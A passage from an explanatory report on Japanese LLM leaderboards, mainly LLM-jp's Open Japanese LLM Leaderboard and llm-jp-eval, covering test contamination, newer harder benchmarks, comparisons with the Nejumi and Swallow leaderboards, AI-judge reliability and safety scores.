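LLM-jp left jaster out of its second generation of models because it affected scores, but has since brought it back. Liu and colleagues list 334,807 jaster prompts among the sources for LLM-jp-4, again from the training splits only. Jaster made up less than 2% of the text in the main tuning stage, so its effect is probably much smaller than in 2023. Some of LLM-jp-4's score on LLM-jp's own benchmark may still come from this training, which complicates comparisons with other models. On the Japanese part of a newer version of llm-jp-eval, the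 larger LLM-jp-4 model averaged 0.605, almost level with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B at 0.608 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at 0.604.

### Harder tests and a second version

That newer version, llm-jp-eval 2, is LLM-jp's main response to the limits of the old tests. According to Miyao, the dataset list now includes GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, in English and Japanese. The list also includes JHumanEval for code and problems from the American competition AIME for mathematics. LLM-jp also added a test of instruction following and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

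Harder questions separate models that look equal on average. LLM-jp-4 and gpt-oss-20b were almost tied on the Japanese average, but they scored 0.520 and 0.670 on the English version of GPQA. Harder questions also leave more room for improvement, since all the open models that Liu and colleagues compared did poorly on Humanity's Last Exam. Liu and colleagues report separate averages for Japanese and English, which makes it easier to see when a model is relying on skills that carry over from English. The larger LLM-jp-4 model, for instance, scored well below the other two on the English average, with 0.650 against 0.714 for Qwen3-8B and 0.704 for gpt-oss-20b.

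It is less certain that the new tests measure more kinds of ability. Many are exams or mathematics problems, the two categories that Han and colleagues found most closely tied to general ability. Saito and colleagues found that such skills transfer easily from English. The instruction-following test more clearly measures something new. The jculture questions would help too, but they belong to a separate tool in which a language model grades the answers. Contamination also remains possible, because developers can still find the new questions, or the English originals, and train on them.

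In November 2025 Miyao announced that version 2 of the leaderboard "will be released soon". The only later trace of it is an entry in a third-party directory, MeshKore's *open-japanese-llm-leaderboard-v2* (2026), which lists a page of that name on Hugging Face under LLM-jp's account. MeshKore first indexed the page on 15 May 2026, when it had three likes or stars. The entry seems to have been generated automatically, since its sample code tries to load the leaderboard as a language model. It is good evidence that LLM-jp had created a page by that date, but it lists no tests or results, and its field for recent activity is blank. It is therefore unclear what version 2 tests or whether it is active.

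## How it compares with other Japanese leaderboards, and who uses it

Two other leaderboards rank models on Japanese tasks. Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking machine-learning experiments, runs Nejumi. A team at the Institute of Science Tokyo that also develops the Swallow models runs the Swallow leaderboard. Both operators choose the models themselves and include closed ones.

| | Open Japanese LLM Leaderboard | Nejumi | Swallow |
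|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | LLM-jp with Hugging Face | Weights & Biases | Swallow team |
| Who chooses the models | Anyone who submits one | The company | The team |
| Closed models | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test data | Public | Partly restricted | Public benchmarks |
| What it tests | Language tasks, exam questions, simple arithmetic, short programs | Language tasks, conversation, software development, toxicity, bias | Knowledge of Japan, science, mathematics, code, translation, following instructions, conversation |
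| Scoring | Automatic metrics, no AI judge | Automatic metrics, plus an AI judge for conversation | Automatic metrics, plus an AI judge for conversation |
| Latest dated activity | November 2025 | September, probably 2025 | May 2026 |

Swallow has the most recent recorded update. According to the Swallow Project's change log, on 8 May 2026 the team added GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 and LLM-jp-4 and stopped testing older families such as Gemma 2. Weights & Biases made the fourth version of Nejumi because existing benchmarks had become saturated, according to its page, *Nejumi LLM Leaderboard 4*. A saturated benchmark no longer separates models because so many of them score near the top.

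LLM-jp's leaderboard was still using llm-jp-eval 1.4.1 in November 2025. Miyao (宮尾), Murawaki (村脇) and Sugawara (菅原) (2025) reported in *評価・チューニングWG 研究成果報告* that it had tested 862 models by then. Keeping one version makes old and new entries easier to compare, but it also means the tests are still those chosen in 2024. Swallow has changed its tasks several times, so its averages from different dates are not comparable.

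Swallow's leaderboard includes closed models, so readers can compare them with open ones, which they can't do on LLM-jp's leaderboard because it ranks only open models. In August 2025, *Swallow LLM Leaderboard v2* reported an average score over five Japanese tasks of 0.891 for GPT-5 and 0.823 for the best open model, which was from Alibaba's Qwen3 series.

### Shared tests

Nejumi is not an independent check on LLM-jp's ranking. Weights & Biases developed an earlier version, Nejumi Neo, in partnership with LLM-jp and Stability AI, according to Keisuke Kamata's *Nejumi Leaderboard release 20240702* (2024). Kamata also co-wrote the 2024 paper on llm-jp-eval. Nejumi Neo combined question-and-answer benchmarks with tests of Japanese text generation (Yamamoto, Kamata and Shibata, 2024, *Development of a Comprehensive Evaluation Leaderboard for Japanese Language LLMs*).

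The third version kept that mixture. Weights & Biases' *Nejumi LLM Leaderboard3* lists ten working categories of general language ability. Five of them, including translation and English, used only the llm-jp-eval tests, which the company calls jaster. Three more combined jaster with MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, and two used MT-Bench alone. The other half of the total score covered alignment, meaning how safely and obediently a model behaves. The ethics score in that half came from JCommonsenseMorality, which is also on LLM-jp's leaderboard.

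A model that does well on both rankings has therefore partly passed the same test twice. However, Nejumi 3 gave two worked examples where LLM-jp gives four, and it used only 100 questions from each dataset. With so few questions, a score of 70% on one dataset has a margin of error of about nine points either way, though averaging over many datasets reduces the effect on the total. Nejumi 4 still has columns for jaster beside its newer tests.

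Swallow is more independent of llm-jp-eval, at least for models that developers have tuned for users, which it has tested with its own program since August 2025. It still uses llm-jp-eval 1.3.0, among other tools, to test plain pretrained models.

### Public and restricted questions

Public questions let outsiders rerun a test and find mistakes in it, but they also make contamination easier. Keeping the questions private reduces that risk, but readers then have to trust the operator. Weights & Biases says it restricts access to Nejumi's data, which Han and colleagues object to, because the licences of some alignment datasets forbid redistribution or unauthorised commercial use. It asks companies to quote only the general language score in press releases. Licence restrictions like these protect against contamination less well than keeping the test set from everyone outside the company.

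Weights & Biases publishes Nejumi's scripts and lets readers look at individual questions and answers, so the leaderboard is more open than the word "private" suggests. Lin used this access to discover that correct arithmetic answers were scoring zero.

Since May 2026, the Swallow team has used only the problems added in the latest version of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. This is a possible compromise because anyone can still inspect the problems, but they have had less time to enter training data. Keeping the set current takes regular work, and after each change, new scores can't be compared with earlier ones.

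LLM-jp has more reason than the other two to worry about contamination, because it accepts models from strangers and doesn't require them to disclose their training data. Adding a small private test to the public ones would give it some protection, but would make the leaderboard slightly less open.

### Open-ended answers and safety

Matching an answer against a reference works for a label or a number, but not for judging whether advice about planning a wedding is good or whether a model should have refused a dangerous request. LLM-jp chose this limit deliberately. Miyao presents the absence of AI judges in llm-jp-eval as a guarantee of objectivity.

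The results on the jculture questions support Miyao's caution. Human graders rated LLM-jp's model and GPT-4 almost equally, but an AI judge scored LLM-jp's model clearly higher, at 2.75 to 2.29. These results are informal and cover only a handful of models. But Lin found a more basic failure in the Japanese version of MT-Bench, where some of the highest-scoring models were not answering in Japanese.

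LLM-jp does use AI judges, in a separate program called llm-jp-judge. Nakayama (中山), Kodama (児玉) and colleagues (2025), in *llm-jp-judge*, tested nine models with GPT-4o as the judge. The program grades the quality of single answers, conversation on MT-Bench, and safety. For safety it uses 336 questions from AnswerCarefully, a Japanese dataset designed to draw out dangerous replies. The judge sees a reference answer and gives each reply a score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 means the reply is harmful, 3 means it is safe but unhelpful or otherwise seriously flawed, and 4 or 5 means it is acceptable. Six of the nine models scored as follows:

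| Model | Harmful answers | Acceptable answers | Japanese MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| llm-jp-3-172b-instruct3 | 3.6% | 92.9% | 6.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5% | 92.6% | 8.61 |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 74.4% | 8.35 |
| Llama 3.1 Swallow 70B | 11.9% | 83.9% | 7.36 |
| Qwen2-72B | 22.9% | 71.1% | 7.55 |
| Llama-3-ELYZA-JP-8B | 34.8% | 48.2% | 5.97 |

LLM-jp's model had the lowest rate of harmful answers of the nine models but the second-lowest score for Japanese conversation, so ranking them by either number alone would be misleading. The safety result also calls for some caution because LLM-jp researchers created AnswerCarefully, and the consortium has since used the dataset's training questions to tune LLM-jp-4.

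LLM-jp's newer model scores below GPT-4o, which its earlier model had beaten. On the same 336 questions, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, Liu and colleagues report an average of 3.70 out of 5 for the larger LLM-jp-4 model and 4.00 for GPT-4o. In 2025, the 172-billion-parameter model scored 4.53 and GPT-4o scored 4.13, but the judge was different, so scores from the two years can't be compared directly.

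LLM-jp needed human grades to find out whether its judge could be trusted. Inoue (井之上), Ando (安藤) and colleagues (2025) collected them for ten models on 484 Japanese prompts in *日本語を対象としたLLMの大規模人手評価*. The 53 raters included professional annotators and students. Two or three of them scored each answer from 1 to 5 for relevance, fluency, accuracy and detail, and then overall. They had to check facts with search engines or books. Professionals reviewed 637 answers after the raters disagreed sharply about their accuracy.

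Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on every criterion. The best Japanese-specialised model, CyberAgent's CALM3, trailed both Claude and GPT-4 on relevance and accuracy. Accuracy correlated most strongly with the raters' overall judgement, at 0.85, compared with 0.58 for fluency.

Nakayama and colleagues then compared the judge's scores with the human scores on 101 of these prompts. Across the ten models, the correlation was 0.94 for overall quality and 0.92 for accuracy, but only 0.48 for fluency. For safety, they used separate human grades for twelve models, and the correlation was 0.98 for the rate of harmful answers. The judge therefore ranks models much as people do. But it scores accuracy, the quality that mattered most to the human raters, too generously, a problem Nakayama and colleagues leave for future work.

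LLM-jp publishes both the program and the human grades, but neither counts toward the leaderboard's AVG. Someone choosing a model for a public chatbot would need to look up its safety separately.

### Evidence of use

The best evidence that people use the leaderboard is the number of models it has results for, which rose from 144 in January 2025 to 862 by that November. This total does not show how many people submitted models, because the builders were queuing models before the launch, one developer can submit dozens of variants, and LLM-jp's reports do not break the total down by submitter.

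Other signs that people use it are weak. The leaderboard's page had 17 likes in the early snapshot of LLM-jp's code, from around the launch, and 73 in a Hugging Face listing from February 2025. The English leaderboard had about 12,600 in the same listing, although it had been open far longer and served a much larger community. There is little sign of press coverage beyond the organisers' own announcements.

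Model developers seem to cite the leaderboard rarely. AlphaNeural's *Tora 12B*, a copy of a model's description page, does list it among its references, but this does not show that the ranking influenced anyone's choice of model.

The use of llm-jp-eval, the program behind the leaderboard, is much better documented. In a 2024 Hugging Face post, written before the leaderboard existed, Lin called it one of the most widely used Japanese benchmarks. Nejumi and Swallow adopted it, and Saito and colleagues used version 1.3.0 in their study of 35 models. These groups ran the program themselves, so their work doesn't show that they used the public ranking.

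### Criticism from developers

Lin also doubted that everyone understood what a good score on llm-jp-eval meant, although much of the Japanese community had begun to treat it as a "gold standard". Lin's team had mixed the public training sets into its tuning data and seen its models' Japanese improve. But Lin also tested LLM-jp's original jaster models, which were tuned mainly on those sets, and found that they had lost basic coherence in Japanese and could no longer give answers longer than one word.

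The Swallow team's criticism is the most thorough, because the team compared several testing programs before building its own. Its earlier method, like llm-jp-eval's, gave the model worked examples and asked for only the answer. According to *Swallow LLM Leaderboard v2*, this method was adequate for factual questions, translation and summarization but failed for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 scored as much as 30 points too low on mathematics and science.

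The new method puts each question in the model's own chat format, lets the model reason at length, and scores only the final answer. The team considered llm-jp-eval as a base but chose Hugging Face's lighteval, which made it easier to extract answers from free text and run tests on generated code. The team could also use it to reproduce the published scores of DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and Qwen3.

LLM-jp's leaderboard probably underrates reasoning models too, since version 1.4.1 of its program expects short answers in a fixed format. The models may lose fewer than 30 points, because the leaderboard's arithmetic problems are much simpler than the ones Swallow used.

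*JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a paper from the developers of the Shisa models, raises a narrower objection about translation. It says llm-jp-eval's COMET scores are valuable but largely saturated, so they often fail to distinguish between two good translations. The paper instead has an AI judge compare each model's translations with those of a fixed group of other models. According to *shisa v2.1*, the same developers built tests of role-play and translation to fill gaps they had found in Japanese evaluation tools.

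Lin is also a Shisa developer, so most of this published criticism comes from two groups, both of which make models that compete with LLM-jp's. Their points are specific enough to check, but they don't show what Japanese developers in general think of the leaderboard.

### LLM-jp as developer and examiner

LLM-jp builds models, owns the test, publishes the ranking and uses the test to promote its work. When NII released a trial version of the 172-billion-parameter model, it announced a score of 0.547 on llm-jp-eval 1.4.1, ahead of 0.538 for a version of GPT-3.5. That lead of 0.009 is weak evidence that the LLM-jp model is better, because tuning on jaster alone had once raised an LLM-jp model's score by much more than that.

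The leaderboard's code and questions are public, which is the best reply to the charge of bias. A rival who suspects unfair marking can rerun the test on any open model. This is a good defence against errors and favouritism in the scoring, but a weaker one against bias in the choice of tasks or their weights, and it does not protect against a developer who trains on closely related material. In June 2025 the Swallow Project added a note about "in-domain evaluation" (testing a model on the same kind of data it was trained on) to its results for LLM-jp's llm-jp-3.1 models.

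The other operators have interests of their own. Weights & Biases offers to set up private leaderboards for companies. The Swallow team ranks its own models, though it admitted in August 2025 that these models had difficulty reaching high average scores on its new tests.

LLM-jp has been similarly frank about LLM-jp-4. In the model's technical report of October 2026, Liu and colleagues use llm-jp-eval 2.1.3. The larger new model averages 0.605 in Japanese, up from 0.307 for the previous flagship. They also report that it trails Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b on the AIME mathematics problems, scoring 0.400 on the 2024 set and 0.300 on the 2025 set. LLM-jp ran all these tests itself, and the report lists no leaderboard positions.

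The consortium tested its next release, LLM-jp-4.1, with swallow-evaluation-instruct, a program from the competing Swallow team. NII's *大規模言語モデル「LLM-jp-4.1」シリーズを公開* (2026), published on 28 September, says the new models beat LLM-jp-4 models of the same size in mathematics, science and following instructions, but gives no figures. Using another group's test still addresses the conflict of interest better than another llm-jp-eval score would, though the two groups are close. Two of the leaderboard's builders held posts at the Institute of Science Tokyo, and the education ministry project that LLM-jp's research centre carries out helped pay for Swallow's work.
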